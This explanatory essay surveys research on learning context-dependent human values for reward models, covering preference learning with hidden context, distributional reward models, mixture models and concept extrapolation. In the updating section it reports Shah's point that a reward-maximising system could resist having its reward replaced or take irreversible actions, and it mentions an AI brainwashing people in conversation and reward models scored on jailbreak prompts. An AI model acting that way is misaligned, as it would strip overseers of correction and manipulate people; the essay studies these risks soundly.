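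The robot learns the calibrated features by asking what the paper calls contextual feature queries. It shows a person two situations and asks in which one it better respects a particular feature. For distance from a laptop, one situation might have the robot holding an empty mug, and the other a full mug dangerously close to the laptop. The person can also answer that the two are equal, so the robot can learn that distance from the stove doesn't matter when the stove is off. The robot fits the function φ′ to the answers using a Bradley–Terry model, then learns the weights from ordinary preference comparisons.

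The robot doesn't have to be told which parts of the situation count as context. In the experiments, a situation was a list of 23 numbers giving the position and orientation of the robot's hand, the positions of nearby objects, and two contextual facts, such as the heat of the stove and the fullness of a cup. The robot had to learn which of these numbers affected each feature.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tabletop tasks, in which a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The rival methods had to learn the effects of context while learning a shared representation from one or more training rewards. Each method received 100 preliminary queries when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three, then learned ten new rewards from preference comparisons.

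Calibrated features needed a tenth as many preference comparisons as the rival methods to reach the same accuracy. With only 5 to 10 comparisons, they were up to 15% more accurate when context affected a single feature. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features. Some of the larger advantage may come from the researchers' assumption in the single-feature tests that a user could say which feature depended on context, so their method used all 100 preliminary queries on that feature.

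Twelve people also taught a robot in person. Each participant answered 100 queries about how far the robot should stay from a person when carrying utensils of different sharpness, and another 100 about how far it should stay from a stove at different heats. They then rated four unlabelled models, which had learned from the first 25 queries, the first 50, all 100, or none. Participants rated all three trained models above the untrained one, and the 50-query model above the 25-query one. Ratings levelled off after 50 queries.

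Six of the 12 participants had broadly the same preference about the robot's distance from a person, while the other six described five different variations. Seven agreed about the stove, and the other five each had a different preference. A robot could reasonably start with the common pattern, but it would have to learn the rest from its owner. Each household would have to answer the queries afresh, so the small number of queries matters more.

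The learner picked its pairs of situations at random, which can leave important regions poorly covered. As a result, some of the features learned in simulation still mattered when they should not have, such as when the stove was off or the cup was empty. The researchers did not see these failures in the study with people, which used a small set of discrete contexts. The method also requires base features that people can understand, because they have to answer questions about them.

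### How far the stove case generalises

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues represented each simulated user's values as constant weights over the calibrated features, drawn from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The results are good evidence that the method can recover the effects of context when the underlying values stay fixed, but not that people's values do stay fixed. The study with 12 people doesn't settle this either, because participants taught the robot how context should affect two features, one at a time, but not how to trade one feature against the other.

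A good fit between the equation and people's choices would not prove much either. Suppose an owner cares half as much about the stove whenever guests are waiting. Halving the weight θ changes the reward in the same way as halving the calibrated feature φ′. The equation can therefore represent a real change in value as a change in the importance of a feature, and choices alone cannot show which of the two occurred.

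Contextual queries might reveal whether the owner's values have changed. In these queries, the owner judges in which situation the robot respects the stove distance better, not which situation they prefer. A hurried owner would presumably still say that the robot respects the distance less when it cuts close to the burner, with or without guests. The calibrated feature would then not depend on the guests, and no single weight would fit the owner's preference comparisons. If the robot had recorded when guests were present, that misfit would be a fairly direct sign that the owner's values had changed. Running this test with real people would show whether the stove case is typical much better than simulating more kitchens would.

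The approach seems most likely to carry over to cases where physical facts such as heat, sharpness and fullness determine how a feature serves an aim. A robot can measure these facts. The base features are less clear for the mother who marks examinations. Her son's mark is easy to measure, but how well an act respects fairness or loyalty is part of what the learner is trying to find out.

### Weights that depend on the context

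Some designs let the weights vary with the context. In *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025) score an option *e* in a context *c* as W(c) · G(e). G(e) lists how well the option serves each of several values, and W(c) lists how much weight a particular person gives each value in that context. The weights cannot be negative, and they add up to 1.

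Their main example is choosing a route, where the values might include ecology and security, and the context might be whether the trip is for leisure or business. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a coast road scores 0.8 for ecology and 0.4 for security, while a motorway scores 0.3 and 0.9. On leisure trips, a driver gives ecology a weight of 0.7 and security 0.3, so the coast road totals 0.68 and the motorway 0.48. If she reverses those weights on business trips, the coast road totals 0.52 and the motorway 0.72, so she takes the motorway.

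This divides the reward in the opposite way to calibrated features. Ecology and security mean the same thing in every context and for everyone in the society, and the context changes only how much each value matters. The architecture keeps the two parts separate by learning them from different data. Domain experts compare options on one value at a time, which determines G. The driver's own choices then determine W, given G. This separation relies on the assumption that meanings are fixed. If "security" meant avoiding accidents to the driver on a leisure trip and avoiding delays on a business trip, the method would wrongly fit this as a change in weight. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt leave meanings that vary with context or person to future work.

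Since no weight can be negative, the model cannot represent someone who opposes a value. That may be reasonable for ecology, but it would not fit Dancy's example of someone who likes emptiness in one place and dislikes it in another, unless the developer replaced emptiness with values such as quiet and company.

They also worry that a learner with too much freedom might assign someone different values at 9:00 and at 9:01 if the time of day is part of the context. They recommend limiting the number of contexts that can trigger different weights, for example by grouping similar contexts or using explicit rules. Grouping also helps with the 1,024 contexts, since a driver with four groups needs only four sets of weights. But the grouping is an assumption about when her values change, and if it puts school runs with other leisure trips, the learner will average over any difference between them.

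The 2025 paper is a proposal without experiments. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice on a road network based on Shanghai's. The method gives each value its own component of the reward and each agent its own weights over the components, so the weights vary between agents, whereas in the 2025 proposal they vary between contexts. Even without context-dependent weights, correlations between the values made the road problem harder. If the fast routes are usually also the safe ones, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices whether she cares about speed or safety. A learner with separate weights for each context would have to overcome this in every context, with only a fraction of the data.

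### Partial preferences

The researcher Stuart Armstrong's agenda begins with "partial preferences", which are simple comparisons that a person makes within a limited mental model of a situation, where most of the world stays in the background. He plans to collect a great many of them and combine them into one utility function. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as broadly a kind of inverse reinforcement learning.

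*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the plan to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. One of the robot's partial preferences is that a red cube is better in the red-cube bin than on the floor, with everything else the same. The strength of the robot's answer varies with the phrasing of the question. The learner treats this variation as noise and records an average strength and a standard deviation for each comparison.

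Wording is therefore never an input to the final function, so the system has no reason to choose one wording over another. But an average of two conflicting answers may not be anyone's view. In the disease problem, averaging the results for the two wordings would leave the programmes almost tied, although most people had a clear preference under at least one wording.

The toy model does keep some dependence on the past. In the case with two robots, the first says beforehand that it doesn't matter which of them does the sorting. Asked again partway through, it prioritizes its own sorting until it has caught up with the other robot, and after that it doesn't mind which of them sorts. The synthesis can adopt the later answer by making the utility depend on how much each robot has sorted so far. Whether it does depends on the first robot's "meta-preferences" (its preferences about how to settle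 conflicts between its preferences), or on a default if it has none.

The difficult part is combining comparisons from separate mental models. In *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, Armstrong's earlier method of adding up weighted preferences gives two options the same utility, even though the only direct comparison between them ranks one above the other. The full model has a problem closely related to the one about wordings. The sorting robot dislikes seeing any object move along a conveyor belt towards the exit, but has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and a blue egg elsewhere. Nothing connects the two sets of scores, so the method sets their averages equal. A blue egg at the start of the belt then gets a positive score, although the robot only thinks being there is less bad than being further along. *Full toy model for preference learning* acknowledges that this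 conflicts with common sense, and relies on one of the robot's meta-preferences to remove the scores for the belt.

A person's preferences at work and at home, or in youth and old age, could easily be disconnected in the same way. If someone has never compared outcomes in one context with outcomes in the other, any method that produces a single scale has to add that comparison.

### The moral graph

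In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a "moral graph", a set of statements that one value is wiser than another in a given context, instead of a single numerical scale. They argue that averaging people's values would discard the knowledge of which values are useful where, since someone living alone in a city faces different situations from someone with a large family in a small town.

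They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice and considers part of living well. "Honesty" is too vague to qualify. One person who chooses to be honest pays attention to how others might misread their words, and another to the strength of their evidence, so the graph contains these as separate values. A context is a short description such as "When advising someone in distress".

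A person considers value A "wiser" than value B in a context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need B there. A might clarify what was important about B, or balance B against other things that matter. Which value is wiser can differ between contexts, so the graph can support recommending one value to a doctor and another to a parent without a conflict.

To build a graph, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot, about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, or the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021. GPT-4 interviewed them about what the chatbot should pay attention to and turned their answers into values. It also wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another,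 and participants voted on whether the person in each story had become wiser.

The result had 85 values and 100 connections on which a majority agreed. The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm designed for ranking web pages, to find the best value for each context. A vote that D is wiser than A counts for more if other people have already voted that A is wiser than B. In the abortion case, this seems to have helped people with direct experience of the context. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more votes came in, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes.

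About 89% of participants thought their own value's final position was fair, and the graph of their votes contained only one small cycle. That is surprisingly strong agreement on questions like these. But GPT-4 wrote the stories with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the model's biases could affect the process and that more work is needed to measure how easily a convincing story sways people.

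The paper outlines how developers could turn the moral graph into a reward function. At each point in a conversation, a language model would identify the context and look up the highest-ranked value for it. Human raters or another model would then score possible replies by how well they followed that value. This has the same form as r(s, c), except that *c* is a text label and a value chosen by participants replaces the table of weights. The hard part is then recognising the context correctly, because a system that mistook a distressed user for a curious one would apply the wrong value.

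One of the study's results suggests that the values were less tied to their contexts than the design assumes. The researchers showed participants values from their own question and from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply to their own question. Participants chose values from their own question 38.2% of the time and values from the others 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. It could equally mean that people want much the same things from an adviser whether the subject is abortion or homework, in which case storing the context gains little. The test was not very demanding, though, because the software had already selected values similar in theme to the participant's own.

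## What goes wrong when the context is not recorded

A reward function r(s, c) can use only the context that someone recorded, and ordinary preference data contain little beyond a request, two answers and which answer was preferred. So the weaker claim in the second premise remains, which is that a learner cannot recover context-dependent values from such data.

Suppose a cook compares a noodle recipe with peanuts to one without. In 60% of her comparisons she is cooking for herself, and the peanut recipe is better by 1 unit. In the other 40% she is cooking for a child with a peanut allergy, and the peanut-free recipe is better by 10 units. She always picks the better recipe for whoever is eating, but the data don't record who that was. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore scores the peanut recipe higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and an assistant that follows the scores will serve peanuts every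 time, including to the child. Yet averaged over all her comparisons, the peanut-free recipe is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units.

More of the same data would not help, because a million comparisons would still split 60 to 40. The cook may also have the same values at both meals, wanting everyone to enjoy dinner and nobody to get hurt.

Recording who is eating removes the conflict. The learner can then score peanuts higher for the cook's own meals and lower for the child's, and the assistant can serve each of them the right dish, provided it knows who is eating when it cooks. The cook always makes the same choice within each context, so her choices don't show that the allergy matters ten times as much as the taste. The learner would score peanuts about as far above the alternative for the cook as below it for the child. An assistant that didn't know who was eating would then weigh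 a 60% chance of a gain against a 40% chance of an equal loss, and serve peanuts again.

The learner might do better if the cook were less reliable. If she chose as randomly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, she would pick peanuts for 73% of her own meals and almost never for the child. That is 44% of all comparisons, so the learner would correctly rank the peanut-free recipe higher. But this depends on the exact numbers. If she preferred peanuts for her own meals by 3 units instead of 1, she would pick them in 57% of all comparisons, and the learner would get the ranking wrong even though the peanut-free recipe would still have the larger average benefit (4.0 against 1.8).

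### Ranking by win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out in general what ordinary preference learning does with hidden context. Their main example concerns differences between people. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly pleases most users and badly hurts the few who need it. The same mathematics also covers one person whose preferences depend on the day of the week or on who is coming to dinner.

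They prove that the learner ranks options by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against all the options, counting a comparison with itself as half a win:

BC(a) = (1/n) × [P(a preferred to b₁) + … + P(a preferred to bₙ)]

Here *n* is the number of options, and each probability is an average over the hidden contexts. With two recipes, the peanut recipe's count is (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55 and the other's is 0.45.

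The proof considers the rewards that best fit the comparisons. With these rewards, the total wins that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for each option must equal the option's actual total, because otherwise raising or lowering its reward would improve the fit. Predicted wins rise with an option's reward, so options with more actual wins must have higher rewards. A small penalty on large rewards, which developers often add, does not change the order. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any option any reward. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

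Since the count averages over all the options, the ranking of two recipes can depend on what else the cook compared them with. Suppose the data also include plain rice, which she always likes less than the peanut-free noodles. She prefers the peanut noodles to rice when cooking for herself, but prefers rice when cooking for the child. The peanut recipe then has a count of (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57, and the peanut-free recipe (0.5 + 0.4 + 1)/3 = 0.63. Adding rice to the data therefore makes the learner rank the peanut-free recipe first.

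The extra option can also do harm. In an example from Siththaranjan et al., option *a* is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and nothing in the rest. Option *b* is worth 3 in 90% of contexts and 1 otherwise, and option *c* is always worth 2. Option *a* has the highest average value, 6, against 2.8 for *b* and 2 for *c*, and it wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. But *b* beats *c* 90% of the time, which gives *b* a Borda count of 0.60 to *a*'s 0.57. The learner therefore wrongly ranks *b* first, even though the majority and the average both favor *a*.

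The Borda count also depends only on how an option ranks in each context. A peanut dish can't rank lower than last at the child's table, whether it would disappoint the child or kill them. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving little weight to extreme values is sometimes an advantage, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Hidden context does not always distort the ranking. If it shifts each option's value at random, independently and with the same distribution for every option, the learner ranks the options by their average value, as it should. An annotator's passing moods, for example, would probably do little damage if they affected all answers alike. The allergy does a lot of damage because it affects one recipe far more than the other. So the number of hidden influences on people's judgements is a poor guide to how much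 harm they do.

A better way of analysing the comparisons cannot fix this in general. A second cook might also choose peanuts for herself and the other recipe for her child, but her child only slightly dislikes peanuts, by 1 unit. Her records look exactly like the first cook's, yet peanuts are better for her on average, by 0.6 to 0.4. A method that uses only these records must reach the same conclusion about both cooks, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Siththaranjan and his co-authors use a similar pair of cases to prove the general result that comparisons with hidden context do not determine which option is better on average.

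Numerical ratings would avoid this problem in theory. If the cook rated each recipe on one scale, an ordinary least-squares fit would find each recipe's average rating even with the context hidden. But she would have to use the scale consistently across meals, and if she had rated a dish 10 out of 10 for herself, she could not go higher to show how much more an allergy matters.

### Learning a spread of rewards

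If the learner can't see the context, it may at least be able to notice that something is missing. Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and his co-authors propose, gives each option a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance of preferring *a* to *b* is

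P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. A categorical version instead assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward levels. The spread represents disagreement due to hidden context, so it doesn't disappear as the data grow.

The first test of the method used an artificial problem in which options lie on a line from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its position. For any other option, a hidden coin flip determines whether it is worth double its position or nothing. Ordinary learning again followed the Borda count rather than the average value. The distributional method gave a wide spread of values to the options that the coin flip affected.

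This would not be enough to help the cook if she compared only two recipes. Peanuts win 60% of the comparisons, so the formula has to give them the higher mean. It also can't determine from one pair which recipe has the wider spread, or how wide that spread is. With more dishes in the data, the learner might detect that peanut dishes win and lose in a pattern that one fixed reward can't explain. The 2023 paper does not settle when the method estimates the spread accurately.

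The main experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people judged some pairs of chatbot answers on helpfulness and honesty, and others on harmlessness. When developers train one reward model on both sets, the standard behind each judgement is hidden context. To test whether this matters for safety, Siththaranjan and his co-authors collected jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. Each came with a safe answer and a harmful one. The jailbreak rate in the table is how often a reward model scored the harmful answer higher. The other figure, measured on harmless requests, is how often the model gave the higher score to the answer people judged more helpful.

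| Training data | Method | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Ordinary | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Ordinary | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Normal distribution, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Normal distribution, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Categorical, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

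The cautious score ranks answers by the bottom 1% of their range. For example, instructions for cutting down a stop sign score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so their range is wide and its bottom end is low. The jailbreak rate was 25.1% with ordinary learning and 13.4% with the better distributional version using the cautious score, which lowered accuracy by 2 points. Without the cautious score, both distributional versions did worse than ordinary learning, so detecting the hidden context helped only when the researchers also used that score.

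Caution helps when the hidden context can make an option terrible, as with peanuts or dangerous instructions, but it would not help in every case. Grant information, for example, is mildly annoying to most students and very valuable to a few. If leaving it out counts as neutral, a system that scores options cautiously would score including it by the annoyance, and would still leave it out.

The method also detected that information was missing from the combined data. The researchers calculated the share of the variation in reward that the visible text could explain. For the normal version, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness data, 0.77 with harmlessness data and 0.53 with both. The categorical version gave lower figures (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so the measure is better for comparing datasets than for estimating how much hidden context any one of them contains.

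According to an appendix, the context was not really hidden in the original dataset. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so reward models could infer from the prompt which standard applied. To hide the context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what hidden context does, but weaker evidence of how often context is hidden in real data, where the prompt sometimes reveals most of what the learner needs.

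### Recovering the contexts from the choices

A more ambitious approach is to try to infer the separate rewards behind the choices and how often each applies. For the cook, the learner would look for one reward that favours peanuts and applies 60% of the time, and another that rejects them and applies 40% of the time. Statisticians call this kind of model a mixture. For rankings, the usual choice is a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, which extend Bradley–Terry by assuming that a person picks a favourite from all the options, then a favourite from the rest, and so on.

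Zhao and Xia (2019) prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that pairwise comparisons alone do not identify a mixture of two or more Plackett-Luce models, however many options there are. For example, suppose one cook ranks curry above soup above salad half the time and reverses the order the other half. Another ranks soup above curry above salad half the time and also reverses it the other half. Both split evenly on every pair, so if each comparison comes from a separate occasion, no number of comparisons can tell the two cooks apart. A few complete rankings could, because soup always comes in the middle for the first cook and curry for the second.

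Rankings help because all the comparisons within a ranking share the same context. Zhao and Xia show that a mixture of two models over four or more options becomes identifiable if, for example, people rank four options at a time or make single choices from menus of two, three and four. The negative result shows only that some mixtures would produce exactly the same data as a different mixture, and earlier work that Zhao and Xia cite found conditions under which pairwise comparisons are enough.

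Even complete rankings can contain too little information when there are few options. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) shows that rankings of 2*k* − 1 options or fewer do not identify a mixture of *k* models, so three contexts need at least six options. Its example is an earlier analysis of an Irish election that found four voting blocs in rankings of five candidates, where a different set of blocs might have fitted the rankings equally well. With eight options, however, rankings identify almost every mixture of up to six models.

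In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) apply these results to robots. They note that sorting the data by person would not solve the problem, because a usually timid driver may drive more aggressively when in a hurry. They instead have people rank several possible robot movements at once, using an algorithm to select the movements whose ranking is expected to be most informative. Their experiments combined data from users with different preferences, including about which shelf a robot should put a banana on, so they are better evidence about disagreement between people than about how one person's preferences change with context.

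If the learner succeeded, it would infer the cook's two sets of preferences and how often each applies, but not which set applies tonight.

### Options the person did not consider

The options a person chose between are also part of the context. In a preference comparison, the developers know the options because they presented them, but a system that learns from everyday behaviour has to infer which options the person had.

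*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives an example in which a supermarket sells a cheap packet of peanuts in dull packaging and a more expensive one with fewer peanuts and flashy packaging. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

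The mistake is in the choice formula's sum of exponentials, which should cover only the options the person considered. If she considered only one packet, her chance of picking it is 1 whatever her tastes are, so the purchase is no evidence about them. If the sum also includes the second packet, the purchase is wrongly counted as evidence for the wrong reward.

Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of this error in simulated grids containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path among those they considered, and the robot inferred a reward from it while assuming the person had considered a different set. The median loss was zero for every type of error, so the robot often behaved as well as it would have with the correct set. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the errors cancel out on average if the person would give the same demonstration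 either way and the robot is equally likely to err in either direction.

The worst results came when the person and the robot each considered some paths that the other didn't, and only the robot considered the best path. In a separate test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava, and learned a badly wrong reward. The supermarket case is similar, because the shopper missed the better packet. In extreme cases, the robot can infer the opposite of the truth.

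### Supplying the context

The natural remedy is for developers to record the context. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) develop this idea for chatbots in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They note that human annotators sometimes agree on which of two answers is better only about 65% of the time, and attribute much of the difficulty to requests that leave too much unspecified. The best answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. They propose first identifying the context and then predicting which answer is better in it.

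They show that the total error is at most the sum of two parts: the error the model would make if given the true context, and the difference between its predictions for the true context and for the one it guessed. Suppose a model has learned the cook's preferences exactly, so that peanuts lead by 1 when she cooks for herself and trail by 10 when she cooks for the child. Given the true context, its error is zero. But if it assumes she is cooking for herself when she is cooking for the child, it will be wrong by 11. Good predictions within each context reduce the problem to identifying the context, but mistakes there can still be dangerous.

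To test the prediction step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs, so that a change of context always reversed the preference and a model without the context could only guess. In one example, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer about vitamins and history is better if the essay is for a nutrition class, and the answer about restaurant profits is better if it is for a business competition.

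When the context was a scenario, GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller reward model both chose correctly 75% of the time. Training the smaller model on examples of this kind raised its accuracy to 96%. When the context was a direct statement of what the answer should contain, training raised its accuracy from 87% to 99%. These test examples resembled the training examples, and the researchers had designed them to be easy once the context was known. On another team's dataset, where the context was a set of instructions to the chatbot, the trained model reached 79%, up from 68% before training.

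Reward models can ignore the context even when it is included in their input. One test instructed models to give higher ratings to worse answers, which should have reversed their preferences. One version of Llama 3 still matched the original preferences 87% of the time, compared with 88% without the instruction. The specially trained model did much better on that dataset, matching them only 29% of the time, but the figure was 52% on real chatbot conversations.

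On those real conversations, which came from a site called Chatbot Arena, the trained model correctly predicted users' preferences 77.2% of the time with no added context. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the request and the two answers, accuracy rose only to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the user had preferred, the context it wrote raised accuracy to 90.9%. Part of that gain comes from the context giving away the preferred answer, so 90.9% is not a realistic target. Still, the contrast suggests that a reward model can use the right context well, and that the hard part is finding out what that context is.

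When the context was not recorded, a few earlier choices by the same person may help. Pitis and his co-authors invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. Without a profile, the trained model agreed with these choices 53% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 64% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from two choices, and to 76% with one inferred from 32. With the true profile, it was 80%. For one user, whose tastes ran against the model's default assumptions, a profile inferred from 32 choices raised agreement from 31% to 76%.

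These results are encouraging for disagreement between people, but a profile stays the same from one request to the next. The cook's profile would include that she likes peanuts and sometimes feeds a child who is allergic to them, but not who is eating tonight. The users were also artificial, so the study shows that a model can recover preferences that another model generated from a short description. Real people's preferences may be harder to summarise in a paragraph.

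The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow a stated context more reliably. The rubrics that developers now use for open-ended tasks serve much the same purpose as the one-line criteria in the pineapple example. A rubric written for a particular request can include its context, for instance by requiring that any recipe be safe for a guest with an allergy, but only if the person writing it knows about the allergy.

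### What remains hidden

Some context stays hidden because the annotator is not the user. A paid annotator comparing two answers to a stranger's medical question has to guess who is asking, and recording the annotator's own circumstances would not reveal whether the stranger was a doctor. Users may also withhold relevant facts, especially about money or illness, often for good reasons. Evaluators sometimes cannot see everything the AI system did, which is a separate problem that Casper and colleagues describe. Recording the evaluators' circumstances would not solve it.

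People can't report influences they haven't noticed. The office workers who chose next week's snack in the late afternoon would probably have said they wanted a chocolate bar, not that they were hungry. Logging the circumstances of a choice may work better here than asking people about them. If the system recorded the time of each order, it could learn that afternoon orders contain more chocolate, even if no worker mentioned hunger. But a log only includes what somebody thought to record, and logging everything brings back the problem of learning from too many combinations of facts.

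The remedy is much simpler for the cook. A system that detected that her preference for peanuts varied widely could ask who was eating before it chose a recipe, and she could answer in a few words. Such questions are useful when people know which fact matters and are willing to share it. They would probably help in many of the most dangerous cases, since people usually know about the allergies in their own household, but they would help much less with moods and fatigue.

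## Values in circumstances people have not met

The cook can answer a question about dinner because she already knows what she wants for a child with an allergy, but people may have no answer about circumstances that nobody has faced. The third premise of the argument from context, that a reward learned in present contexts misleads in new ones, is therefore most worrying for those circumstances.

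### Votes for copies

Rohin Shah gave an example of such a context in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). Most people in democracies value equal votes. But if minds could run as software, anyone could easily copy themselves, and if each copy had a vote, one person could make millions of copies and decide every election. Shah thinks this would be bad, but that people's current values probably support it, because nobody has really thought the question through.

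A learner today would find plenty of evidence that people want each adult to have one vote and no individual to control the result. In a country with 30 million voters, both wishes are easy to satisfy together. Once somebody can add 31 million copies of themselves to the electoral roll, the two wishes conflict, and no past choice shows which one people would give up. The kitchen robot's data had a similar gap, but its owner could have filled it by turning on the stove.

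Shah describes two ways to understand the example. In the first, each person has a single, very long-term value function that determines what they would want in any environment. People are then badly mistaken about most of it, since they know only the part that applies to their current environment. In the second, values are the narrower things that guide people now. A learner could infer those, allowing for biases, but developers would still need to work out what to do as the values change. Shah thinks that people usually mean the narrow kind when they talk about values.

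The choice affects the diagnosis more than the outcome. If people have one long-term function, an egalitarian who refuses votes to copies has discovered something about what she always wanted, and the rival view is right that the problem is missing knowledge. If values are narrow, her values have changed. In both cases, a system that kept maximising the reward it had learned before copying existed could let whoever made the most copies win elections.

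Shah concluded, "fairly confidently", that developers should not infer a utility function by IRL and then optimise it over the long term. He still thought IRL was a good tool for the present, for example to teach a household robot not to break vases. He wanted systems that do what people want now and adapt as people change their minds. So his argument is mostly against ambitious value learning.

### Values that suit narrower settings

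Technology has changed people's attitudes before. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, gives the example of contraception, which changed attitudes to sex, marriage, and the rights and social role of women. Artificial wombs, if anyone builds them, could change attitudes to parenthood in ways nobody can fully predict. Ammann argues more generally that people have limited minds and do not start life with a complete picture of the world, so they will sometimes meet situations on which they have no view. She counts forming a view as a change in their values.

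Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that some deeply held values make sense only in narrow contexts. His example is moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In his opinion, one of these five no longer makes sense in the modern world and three others make only partial sense. People keep these values even where they can't satisfy them, and he thinks this is partly why they find modern life difficult. He suggests that this could be a reason to preserve or recreate the settings that suit the values. For a reward learner, even a sincere and strongly held value can therefore be a poor guide outside those settings.

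Two ordinary judgements can also come into conflict. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, observes that people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation between two people who disagree, while most people object to brainwashing someone into total obedience. Nobody has had to choose between these judgements, because no human can brainwash most others in a ten-minute chat. An AI system might be able to. Armstrong does not measure how hard this would be, and notes only that people have fallen in love in less time. But almost everything people do and say implies that such conversations are fine, and a learner would struggle to tell how far that approval depends on the limits of what conversations have been able to do so far.

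Most people would surely object to this case if someone described it to them in advance. Developers can deal with the new contexts they foresee by asking people about them, but this doesn't cover contexts that nobody thinks to ask about before the system acts.

### Updating the reward

Lucas Perry, who interviewed Shah, suggested continuously updating the reward as people respond to a changing world. Shah thought this broadly reasonable but saw two difficulties. A system that maximises its current reward has a reason to stop people from replacing that reward, because it would probably do worse by it afterwards. Even a system that accepts every update may plan as if its current reward were permanent, and do things that nobody can undo.

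An update to the reward could come too late. Suppose a system that has learned to favour one vote each helps to pass a law giving votes to copies, and someone then makes 31 million copies. The other 30 million voters are horrified, and the developers promptly update the reward to reflect their reaction. But the copies now outnumber those voters and can vote down any repeal.

Shah mentioned some compromises, in which the system could stay uncertain about the true reward, check with people, or keep each learned reward only for a limited time. He thought these were worth exploring but didn't claim that any of them worked. They are more promising for systems with limited power. If a kitchen robot gets a new reward every month, its owner can usually fix any mistakes it made in the meantime.

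### Extrapolating concepts

The system can update only after people have reacted to the new context. Armstrong has worked on a way for it to anticipate their reaction, which he describes in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Developers define a system's goals in terms of features of the world, and features that always occurred together can stop doing so when the system's circumstances or abilities change. Armstrong calls this model splintering. His approach, concept extrapolation, is to extend the old concept sensibly to the new situation.

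Armstrong illustrates the problem with pictures of faces. In training, every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad". The system is rewarded for "happy" pictures, and because the smile and the word always appear together, the rewards are the same whichever one counts. If the system later becomes able to change the text, it can produce unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them. Armstrong wants the system to detect that the smile and the word no longer appear together and to generate several candidate rewards, in this case one for smiles and one for the word.

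Any picture has hundreds of features, each of which is in principle a candidate. Armstrong says that unlabelled examples from the new situation can narrow them down by showing which features stop occurring together. In the voting example, the arrival of copies would separate "one vote for each voter" from "no individual controls the result", and a system could then ask people about those two without considering every possible meaning of equality.

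Armstrong also gives examples from history. The men who wrote "all men are created equal" did not intend women to vote, but he sees a fairly direct line from their words to the suffragettes. Similarly, people's feelings about fairness conflict and depend on how a story is told, yet societies have drawn from them the much simpler principle of legal equality, which has been relatively easy to extend.

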